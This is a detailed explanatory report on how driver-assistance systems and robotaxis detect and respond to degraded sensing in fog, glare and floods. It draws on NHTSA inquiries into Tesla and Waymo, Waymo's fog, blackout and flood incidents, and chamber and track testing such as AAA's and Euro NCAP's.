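A car can use a map to estimate its detection range directly. If its cameras normally detect a certain kind of road sign at 150 metres but now detect one only at 60 metres, and the map shows that nothing blocks the view, their range for such signs has fallen to about 60 metres. An estimate in metres is useful because a speed limit also depends on a distance.

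The car can update the estimate only when it reaches a sign. If signs are 300 metres apart, a car travelling at 29 metres a second (105 km/h) goes about 10 seconds between measurements. Signs are also large and reflective, so a dark car may be harder to detect at the same distance. If a road crew has removed a sign, the software may wrongly conclude that the cameras have failed.

Software can also look for disagreement between sensors. If the radar reports a vehicle 120 metres ahead and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Aher (2026) points out in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* that this method finds a fault only after the disagreement has become measurable. On an empty road, a failed sensor's output may not differ from a working one's. If fog hides a stopped car from both a camera and a lidar, both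 will show a clear road and the software will find no disagreement.

A car with only cameras can compare images from cameras whose views overlap. This helps when mud covers one lens, but much less when fog affects all the cameras.

### Learned visibility monitors

A neural network can learn to estimate visibility from the whole image instead of one chosen feature, but training images with reliable visibility measurements are hard to find. Results also vary widely. *AIR-VIEW* cites a comparison of well-known image networks in which the best was only 52% accurate. However, pilots often need estimates for 10 miles or more, which are harder to make than estimates for the shorter distances that matter to a car.

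Aher avoided the shortage of labels by adding 12 kinds of degradation, including fog, glare, blur and a blocked lens, to clear driving images. Because software added the degradation, its severity was known exactly, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The network learned to estimate the severity of each kind from a single image, and the system combined the estimates into a health index

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ · (1 − s₂)^k₂ · … · (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

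where s is a severity and k a weight that reflects the danger. The weight is 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe problem can pull the whole index down, whereas an average over 12 problems would hide it.

The monitor gave a warning when H fell below 0.8. Aher compared the severity of the degradation at that point with the severity at which YOLOv8, the type of object detector used in *FogDrive*, lost 20% of its score. The table shows how much the severity increased between the warning and this failure.

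| Degradation | Margin between warning and failure |
|---|---|
| Image compression | 0.9 |
| Snow | 0.7 |
| Fog | 0.5 |
| Blocked lens | 0.5 |
| Rain | 0.3 |
| Low light | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 |

The average margin was 0.47. Three standard measures of image quality gave no warning before the detector failed, so general image-quality measures are a poor substitute for a monitor trained on specific degradations.

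These margins are in units of severity, not seconds. A margin of 0.5 gives 30 seconds of warning if fog thickens from none to the maximum over one minute, but only one second if the car drives into the same fog over two seconds.

The monitor also warned of the other five kinds of degradation, including glare, although none of them lowered the detector's score by as much as 20%. A driver might consider many of these warnings false alarms. The glare result also doesn't show how much warning the monitor would give in sun strong enough to make the detector fail.

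Without further training, the monitor recognised the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. This score averages the success rates for each type of weather, so common types don't dominate it. This is a good result for a network trained on artificial weather, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a clear road. Aher also warns that unfamiliar combinations, such as spray on a dirty windscreen, may produce needlessly low health scores.

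The monitor took about 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card, but the test images measured only 224 by 224 pixels. At that resolution, a car 100 metres away in the earlier camera example would be less than two pixels wide. The monitor can detect the general state of the image, but not whether a particular distant car is still visible.

### The network's own uncertainty

Developers can also estimate how uncertain the object detector is. One method runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how much their outputs differ. Another runs a single network several times with some of its connections randomly switched off. Both need extra computing power, and both can miss a hidden object. If every network fails to detect a stopped car, their outputs match and the estimated uncertainty is low.

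In Aher's tests, the detector's ordinary confidence scores also fell too late to give a warning before failure, even though their average followed the detector's performance closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

A third method measures how much an image differs from clear training images. It gave a warning in Aher's tests, with an average margin of 0.19, less than half the trained monitor's. It may also react to harmless but unfamiliar sights, such as an unusually painted tunnel.

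### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms because poor visibility is rare. Suppose visibility is poor in one of every 500 minutes of driving. In 100,000 minutes, 200 then have poor visibility and 99,800 are clear. A detector that catches 95% of the minutes with poor visibility and gives a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones produces 190 correct alarms and 998 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

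Someone who drives an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and one correct alarm every nine days. Many drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, so the developer has a strong reason to raise the threshold. The table shows how the same detector performs as the threshold rises. It assumes that scores follow one bell curve in clear minutes and another of equal width in degraded minutes.

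| False-alarm rate in clear minutes | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 10 | 998 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 162 | 38 | 100 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 120 | 80 | 10 | 92% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% nearly quadruples the number of missed warnings. At the strictest setting, almost every alarm would be justified, but drivers would get no warning in 40% of the minutes when sensing is degraded. They would notice the drop in false alarms every week, whereas a missed warning usually has no consequence because the road ahead is empty. Customer complaints therefore tend to push the threshold up.

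Developers can reduce both errors by using other information. For example, in a valley where one minute in 20 is foggy, 83% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct. Software can also calculate when the car is heading into a low sun, and lower the glare threshold only then. Requiring the problem to last two seconds before warning the driver removes many brief false alarms, but at 105 km/h the car travels another 58 metres in that time.

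The problem can be easy to miss in test results. If half the test images show fog, about 99% of the first detector's alarms will be correct, compared with 16% on the road. A detector that never gives an alarm is still accurate in 99.8% of minutes on the road.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, cases of missed degradation, and cases where the system correctly gave no alarm. It also asked for the thresholds, the date and reason for each change, and the number of test examples with fog, glare or dust. With these figures, the agency can recalculate the results for the mix of conditions on real roads.

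The agency also asked about every FSD update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Tesla has to describe any trade-offs it observed, such as a rise in missed detections.

### What is public about Tesla's system

NHTSA's July letter names two components of Tesla's degradation detection system, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The names suggest that the first belongs to the original camera-only system of 2021 and the second to the update Tesla began on June 28, 2024, but the agency doesn't confirm this. Its questions about training data, scene labels and classification thresholds imply that both are learned classifiers.

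A Tesla patent, *Fail-safe corrective actions based on vision information for autonomous vehicles* (Balakrishnan, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that estimates visibility for parts of the camera images and adjusts the driving to match. According to *How Does Tesla Vision Beat Bad Weather?*, an article by the Tesla accessories seller TParts, the software divides each image into a grid and scores every cell from 0 (clear) to 3 (fully blocked). It also labels the likely cause, so that the car can turn on the wipers for rain or the defroster for condensation.

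According to the same article, the software can suppress braking when it identifies an apparent obstacle as fog or exhaust. This should reduce false braking but could be dangerous if a stopped truck is inside the fog. The patent doesn't establish that Tesla's cars use any of this.

NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two other crashes in which blockage detection failed, both in snowy car parks where Teslas were moving under the control of a phone app. The software did not detect that snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The app showed the blocked view, but neither user stopped the car.

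In the other failure, a scheduling error kept the network that detects a blinded camera from running on one of the side cameras in some cars when FSD was off, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*. Drivers using Autosteer, a simpler steering feature, therefore got no alert if that camera was blocked. UN rules require an alert and prohibit the system from changing lanes in that state, so Tesla recalled the cars and corrected the software. The company said overlapping cameras kept lane changes safe. Testing a detector should therefore include checking that it runs in every driving mode, as well as measuring its accuracy.

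Most other details are secret. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers confidential permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version. In 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla no extra time to provide the alarm counts or explain the alert changes, so both were due on August 12. Neither was public by early December.

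### Giving the driver enough time

At Level 2, detecting the problem helps only if the driver can still act. The table shows how far a car going 29 metres per second travels before the driver responds, and the total stopping distance if the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 89 m |
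| 3 seconds | 87 m | 147 m |
| 6 seconds | 174 m | 234 m |

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, where drivers had no urgent need to take over, times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

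The average takeover time is a poor basis for designing an alert, because many drivers need longer. Takeover studies also usually measure only the time until the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel. In fog or glare, the driver may need more time after that to work out where the road goes and what is on it.

A driver who needs three seconds to react must get the alert at least 147 metres before a stopped car, or about five seconds before reaching it at the original speed. If the cameras can detect a car only within 50 metres, an alert triggered by that detection comes far too late. The system has to warn the driver about poor visibility before it detects any obstacle. FSD failed to do this in time in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

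The form of the alert matters too. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have done so because a milder alert is less annoying when it is false. But a driver looking away from the display can miss a silent alert, and Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asked which alerts a driver can turn off or swipe away.

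An alert also works only if the driver is awake and watching. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, objected to a Tesla feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, warning the company that it could encourage people to rely on the system when they couldn't supervise it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. That may help an attentive driver decide when to switch FSD off, but it can't replace a timely alert.

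A sudden loss of visibility is easier to detect than a gradual one. When a car enters a dust cloud, the contrast drops within a second or two, which software can easily detect. Fog that thickens from an MOR of 1,000 metres to 100 metres over ten minutes reduces the contrast of an object 50 metres away from 86% to 22%, an average of about one percentage point every nine seconds. Driving from open fields into a wood can change the image much faster. Software that compares each image with the previous minute may therefore fail to detect the fog, and the driver may get used to it too.

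A fixed limit avoids this problem, but the developer has to choose it. The car could, for example, sound a chime when the estimated detection range falls below the distance the driver needs to stop. At 105 km/h, that distance would be 147 metres if the driver is allowed three seconds to respond. When fog thickens gradually, there is time for an earlier, quieter notice, but a sudden dust cloud may leave time only for the chime.

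## Deciding what to do when visibility fails: slow down, stop or suspend the service

Unlike a Level 2 car, a Level 4 car has no driver to warn when it detects that its sensors no longer reach far enough, so its software and the company operating it have to choose a response.

### The options and their risks

The table lists the main responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
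|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The sensors still reach far enough for a lower speed | Faster traffic hits the car from behind |
| Change route | The fog is local and the company knows where it is | The detour is foggy too, or many cars crowd onto it |
| Ask remote staff | The software is unsure what it has detected | Staff see the same poor images or answer too late |
| Pull over | There is free space beside the road | The car has to find that space with impaired sensors |
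| Stop in the lane | The car can't safely go any farther | Another car hits it from behind, or it blocks the road |
| Recall the fleet | Bad weather is widespread or forecast | Cars have to drive back through it, and riders lose the service |

Slowing down usually comes first because it shortens the stopping distance and leaves time for the other options. But human drivers on US freeways slow by only 10 to 12% in low visibility, so someone who normally drives at 105 km/h would still be going about 92. To avoid a slower car ahead, that driver needs a distance of

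d = Δv·t + Δv²/(2a)

This is the earlier stopping-distance formula with the difference in speed, Δv, in place of the full speed. The table again assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed of the automated car | Distance the driver behind needs |
|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 23 m |
| 30 km/h | 47 m |
| Stopped | 85 m |

In fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 50 metres, an object 85 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast, so a driver approaching from behind would almost certainly see an unlit, stopped car too late. Hazard lights help, but on a fast road an automated car should keep moving slowly toward an exit if its sensors allow it.

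On a city street with traffic at 40 km/h, a driver needs only about 25 metres to avoid a stopped car. In the same fog, the stopped car keeps 22% of its contrast at that distance, so stopping on such a street is much less dangerous.

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it takes time. At 20 km/h, a car that has to search 200 metres of kerb for a gap keeps driving for 36 seconds after detecting that its sensors are inadequate. It could also hit a cyclist or pedestrian at the edge of the road. On a freeway, the shoulder is safer than a traffic lane, but another driver who can't see the lane markings may drift onto it and hit the stopped car.

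Remote staff can help when the software is unsure about something the cameras show clearly, such as an unusual set of cones. They are less useful in fog because they can't see farther through it than the car's sensors can. They may still know things the car doesn't, such as where the fog ends or which streets other cars have just used.

A stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition, so a company can correctly report that its car reached one even if the car was blocking a road. Whether the car stops at the kerb or in the lane should depend on the speed of the traffic, how far its sensors can still detect objects and how long it is likely to stay there.

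### The fog halt in Balboa Terrace

The best-known case of automated cars stopping for fog happened on April 11, 2023, in Balboa Terrace, a residential neighbourhood in San Francisco. Shortly before 6 a.m., while it was still dark, five empty Waymo cars stopped on San Aleso Avenue. Four were in the traffic lane and the fifth straddled the centre of the road, according to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*.

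Gene Valla, who lived nearby, flashed his headlights at the stopped cars, then got out and found them empty and "just idling", according to Autobody News. Another driver eased past them, while Valla backed out of the intersection and drove home around the block. He estimated that at least six minutes passed before the first car moved.

Jalopnik described the street as impassable until the fog cleared. Valla's account suggests that the cars blocked most of the road but that a careful driver could squeeze through. Either way, an ambulance or a fire engine would have had trouble getting through.

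Waymo told Jalopnik that the cars had met "very dense fog", pulled over and then left by themselves as it began to clear. But at least one car had stopped across the centre of a road. Anchorage Daily News' *San Francisco is a postcard from a driverless car future* (2023) more accurately reports that the cars "tried to pull over". They seem to have recognised the fog correctly but failed to park properly.

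Waymo promised software updates to improve its "fog and parking performance". The parking updates address where the cars stopped. Waymo did not specify whether the fog updates would make the cars drive on in denser fog, slow down earlier, avoid foggy streets or do something else. It also did not publish the visibility at the time, and its permits allowed some fog without setting a numerical limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars had left their operational design domain (ODD).

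### What Waymo has published about fog

Waymo had been measuring fog for some time before the halt. Its *A fog blog* (2021) describes cars that carry extra instruments on horn-like mounts to measure the density of fog droplets. Waymo used the data to simulate fog when there was none and to train its ordinary sensors to recognise local weather. According to the article, the cars also leave more space behind the vehicle ahead in fog, and wipers, puffs of air and water-repellent films keep their sensors clean.

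The article includes two photographs with measured visibility. Waymo describes an MOR of 500 metres as very foggy and says that air with an MOR of 1,300 metres does not look foggy at all. The range equation gives the lidar in the earlier example a range of about 106 metres when the MOR is 500 metres and 144 metres when it is 1,300. Both ranges are ample at city speeds, so the fog that stopped the five cars was probably much thicker than Waymo's "very foggy" example, unless the cars were set to be extremely cautious.

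A year later, Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) announced that each of the company's ordinary cars could measure visibility as it drove. Engineers had combined data from the cars' lidar, radar and cameras with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to produce a numerical measure of meteorological visibility.

Measurements from Waymo's cars add to the limited weather data for the Bay Area. Most official stations are at airports, and one of the others is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the area's clouds, which lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet. Waymo combined its cars' measurements into a fog map of San Francisco that tracks coastal fog as it arrives from the Pacific and burns off in the morning. By November 2022, the company was using such data to run its ride services in San Francisco and Phoenix.

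The Balboa Terrace halt happened five months later. The map may not have shown that fog bank, perhaps because few cars had driven through the neighbourhood before dawn. Or it may have shown the fog, and Waymo's dispatch system let five cars into it anyway. Even when fog is measured accurately, the cars still need somewhere sensible to go.

Neither article gives the accuracy of the visibility measurement, the value at which a car slows down or stops, or the number of trips fog has interrupted. Waymo does not appear to have published these figures since. No later fog halt of this kind seems to have made the news, at Waymo or any other operator. That is mildly encouraging, because Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal and San Francisco is still just as foggy. But reporters rarely cover single cars that stop briefly in fog, and the city's transport agency complained in 2023 that no regulator required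 companies to report blocked traffic.

### Why whole fleets stop together

When five automated cars with the same software and the same visibility threshold drive into the same fog bank, they are almost certain to stop together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If independent problems stopped each car for one minute in 1,000, the chance of finding all five stopped in the same minute would be one in 10¹⁵. Human drivers differ in eyesight, caution and how rushed they are, so some stop in thick fog while others drive on slowly.

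Robotaxis can also block one another. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that they sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first one can't determine how to proceed, the rest get stuck too.

Remote staff can't easily help a whole fleet when visibility fails. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every five hours. That makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps three or four people busy, and a team of ten can handle 600. If fog then makes 300 cars request help at once, the team needs half an hour to answer them all. If each of those cars sends another request every ten minutes, the team receives 1,800 requests an hour and the queue keeps growing.

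Waymo had a similar problem without any fog on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers, which added to the congestion.

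The city's account is much harsher. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Both accounts can be true because Waymo counted successful crossings and the city counted stalled cars, but neither gives the share of crossings that failed.

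Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Such a precaution may become dangerous when a thousand cars follow it. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would need less confirmation.

Other companies have the same weakness. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, for reasons unrelated to weather. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide.

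The first car to meet fog can warn the others, which gives the operator an advantage it lacks in a blackout. Fleet software could then keep other cars out of the area and assign each car already there its own parking place. Limiting how many cars wait in neighbourhoods where fog is likely would also help. Waymo's fog map looks well suited to this, though the company has not described using it this way.

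### Flooded roads are a different problem

Waymo's most serious weather problem in 2026 was water on the road. The car's sensors can detect a flood in clear air, but its depth is hard to judge because muddy water hides the road and a smooth surface reflects much of a lidar beam away from the car.

A detailed map could help a car estimate the depth of still water, because the water's surface is level. If the edge of the water meets the road at a height of 12.0 metres and the map shows that the road dips to 11.4 metres, the water is 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. The estimate will be wrong if the flood has washed the road away, and depth alone isn't enough to judge how strong a current is.

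On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away. No one was hurt.

Waymo recalled the driving system in all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation because a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for potentially dangerous floodwater. The car's perception worked at least well enough to detect the possible danger, but its response was wrong. More sensitive flood detection would not have prevented this if the software still responded to a detection by driving on slowly.

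On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that tightened its weather restrictions and altered its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA noted in its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the permanent remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No such report appears to have become public by early December.

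Despite the interim remedy, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta on May 20 and got stuck. The company halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

Waymo also issued two recalls in November 2026. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they concern closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic by hand. Neither recall is related to fog or flooding.

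### Suspending the service

A company can avoid most of the choices a single car faces in bad weather by keeping its cars off the road. Waymo has done this repeatedly. On December 25, 2025, it paused its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

The timing of a suspension matters. Before a storm on November 18, 2026, Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet but kept some cars in service, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that summarises press reports. At about 10:20 a.m., one of those cars stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco, where water was spouting from manholes. It blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*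 (2026). Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay, which are a few miles apart. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach the support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. That would match what happened during the blackout, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

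Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m., and by then it had stuck cars to deal with. Reducing the fleet had limited how many got stuck, but the cars still on the road faced the same problem.

Waymo's next suspension began before the storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that on Sunday, November 22, the company announced it would stop Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day because of storm forecasts, unusually high tides and official safety advisories. Waymo called the decision proactive. In *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, St. Clair (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the company had agreed to the pause. That account leaves open who first proposed it.

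An early suspension keeps the cars in their depots, where they can't block an ambulance. But riders lose the service, and some of them will drive through the storm themselves. These drawbacks were smaller than usual in this case because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. If the forecast is wrong, the company also loses a day's fares unnecessarily.

Suspending the service too late can make the problem worse, because the cars then have to return to their depots through the conditions that prompted the suspension. During the blackout, Waymo first had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves, which kept the whole fleet from driving onto crowded streets at once.

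Fog warrants a narrower response than a citywide suspension. The fog in Balboa Terrace halted the cars for minutes and covered only part of the city. Closing a few neighbourhoods to new trips until the fog lifted would have avoided that halt and kept the rest of the service running. Flooding justifies a wider and longer suspension because water can remain after the rain stops and may also close the detours.

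### Fog on the Fourth of July

On July 4, 2026, dense fog covered the Golden Gate Bridge and hid most of San Francisco's fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled the same night. Someone comparing a list of stalled robotaxis with the weather records could easily conclude that fog had stopped them, as it had in Balboa Terrace, but on a far larger scale.

The reports point to a different cause. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* describes thousands of people trying to leave after the show, with some drivers trapped past 1:30 a.m. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the event. According to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), Waymo blamed heavy congestion, large crowds and unplanned road closures, and said some cars ran out of charge while idling. Trock (2026) gives the same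 cause in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

Two details support the company's explanation, although it has an obvious interest in blaming the crowds. Tow crews had to remove cars with empty batteries, and fog doesn't drain batteries. Other cars drove off once the traffic cleared, whereas the cars in Balboa Terrace left when the fog lifted.

Fog may still have contributed slightly, for example by making some cars slower to pull out of a jam. Waymo could settle this by publishing the visibility each car measured before it stopped. Until it does, the July stalls should not count as evidence about perception in fog. The same caution applies to November 18, when heavy rain fell on the sensors but the reported obstacle was water on the streets.

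### Is stopping the safer mistake?

City officials have complained about stopped robotaxis for years. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, reported that incidents involving Waymo and Cruise almost tripled in March and April compared with the previous two months, according to ABC7 News' *2 Waymo self-driving cars stall at SF Pride Parade street closures*. That rise may partly reflect more driving or more reporting, and the figure doesn't separate fog from other causes.

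At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption during the blackout and agreed with the city that firefighters and police should not have to move its cars. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company said it had improved its emergency staffing but would not say how many staff it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that at the meeting.

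After the July stalls, Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove that they are ready for extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. State agencies regulate the cars, so he has little power to set such rules himself. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Its record at those events is some evidence that its cars can handle crowds, but little evidence that they can handle fog or storms.

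If the software can't tell whether the road ahead is clear, stopping on a quiet street is still a better error than driving on. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Briefly Sidelines Test Vehicles Due to Fog* called the Balboa Terrace halt "the most minor of mishaps", which was true for the people involved, since five cars delayed a few drivers by several minutes and no injury was reported. A car that drives on without seeing a pedestrian can kill someone in less than two seconds.

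The argument for stopping is weaker on a fast road. At the site of the Rimrock crash, a robotaxi that stopped in its lane would have become another obstacle for drivers blinded by the sun.

It is also weaker for a large fleet. Drivers can get around a blocked street by taking the next one, unless robotaxis have blocked both. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout shows this danger is real, though weather did not cause the delay.

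To weigh these harms against the crashes that stopping prevents, a regulator would need to know how often the cars stop, where and for how long. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

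## Testing perception in bad weather and reading the crash record

Fog and low sun rarely occur when a test team is ready for them, so engineers simulate bad weather in chambers, on tracks and in software before they drive in real conditions. Crash reports add evidence once the cars are in service, but companies don't publish how far their cars drove in each kind of weather.

### Fog and rain chambers

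In a fog chamber, high-pressure nozzles fill a closed hall with water droplets while a transmissometer measures how much of a light beam gets through. Operators convert that reading into a meteorological optical range (MOR).

The fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, where researchers took the lidar measurements described earlier, is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*. It can produce radiation fog, which has small droplets and forms over ground that cools overnight, and advection fog, which has larger droplets and forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface. In 2019, Bijelic and colleagues knew of no other chamber in Europe that could hold both kinds at a steady density.

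Some tests deliberately let the fog density change. Li and colleagues filled the chamber with fog until the MOR was 10 metres and then let the droplets evaporate. In one recording, visibility passed 300 metres within about ten minutes. A single filling therefore covers many densities, but visibility changes so quickly that the researchers have to match each lidar reading to the transmissometer reading taken at the same moment.

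Two fogs with the same MOR can affect a sensor differently if their droplets differ in size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) gives droplet diameters from a few to tens of micrometres. If the droplets are twice as wide, it takes only a quarter as many to block the same amount of visible light, but together they hold twice as much water. Radar loss depends on the water content, so it also doubles, though it stays small.

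The chamber's length limits the speeds for which it can test a sensor's range. With the half-second reaction time and the braking rate of 5 metres per second squared used earlier for speed limits, a car can stop within 30 metres only from about 54 km/h or less. Tests in the chamber can therefore show whether a sensor reaches far enough for a city street, but not for a motorway.

Rain is hard to imitate in a test chamber. A drop 3 millimetres wide falls at about 8 metres a second in natural rain, but reaches only about 5 metres a second if it falls 2 metres from rest. Slower drops stay in the air longer, so at the same rainfall rate there are more of them in front of the sensor, and the test exaggerates how much the rain impairs it. But chamber tests usually omit the dirty spray from other vehicles, which can impair a sensor more than the falling rain does.

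### Track tests and the AAA experiment

A track has room for a whole car to drive at speed towards a soft dummy vehicle, but it is difficult to create bad weather over hundreds of metres of open road. AAA, the American motoring club, simulated rain on the car instead. For its *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), researchers mounted a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran.

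The testers drove 2020 models toward a stationary dummy car at 25 and 35 mph and relied on automatic emergency braking to stop. They planned four runs for each speed and condition. The table leaves out a fourth model, the Volkswagen Tiguan, because its emergency braking turned out to use only radar.

| Car and speed | Collisions, no water | Collisions, sprayed | Impact speeds, sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
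| Buick Enclave, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Toyota RAV4, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 11.7 and 7.6 mph |
| Buick Enclave, 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3.8 mph |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Toyota RAV4, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2.9, 4.0 and 22.1 mph |

AAA reported collisions in 17% of sprayed runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Without water, there were no collisions at 25 mph, and 17% of runs at 35 mph ended in one. The 17% figure for sprayed runs at 25 mph seems to count all 12 planned runs, but AAA made only ten because it stopped testing the RAV4 to protect the car. Of those ten runs, 20% ended in a collision.

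The overall rates are weak evidence about driver assistance in general. At 35 mph, a gap at least as large as four collisions to two, in 12 runs each, would arise by chance about a third of the time. The evidence about the RAV4 is much stronger. The car hit the dummy in five of six sprayed runs and in none of eight without water, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in 1,000.

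The RAV4 results also show why a test should measure more than detection distance. In its worst run, the car warned the driver 132 feet from the dummy and began braking at 77 feet, about the same as in the dry runs, but still hit the dummy at 22 mph. It would have passed a test that recorded only the first detection. The software may have lost the target after the car started to brake.

Lane-keeping problems were more widespread, with cars crossing a lane marking in 11 of 16 sprayed runs at 45 mph, including all four by the Tiguan. AAA also stamped a mixture of dirt and insects onto the windscreens in front of the cameras, but no car hit the dummy in those runs.

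These tests measured only the effect of water or dirt on glass. The air, the road and the radar sensors stayed dry, and AAA avoided low sun, so real rain could have impaired the cars' performance more. The cars are also six years old, and newer software may perform better.

### What Euro NCAP tests now

Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety star ratings, still runs its track tests in good weather. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) requires a dry track, no falling rain or snow, and visibility above one kilometre. In direct sunlight, testers may not drive toward the sun or away from it.

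Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also given credit for robustness, its term for a system still working when conditions vary. Robustness makes up about 10% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions, according to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Rain, fog and sun glare are among the variations, but Euro NCAP doesn't check them on the track. The only glare test in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) uses the dipped headlights of a stopped car at night, with a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

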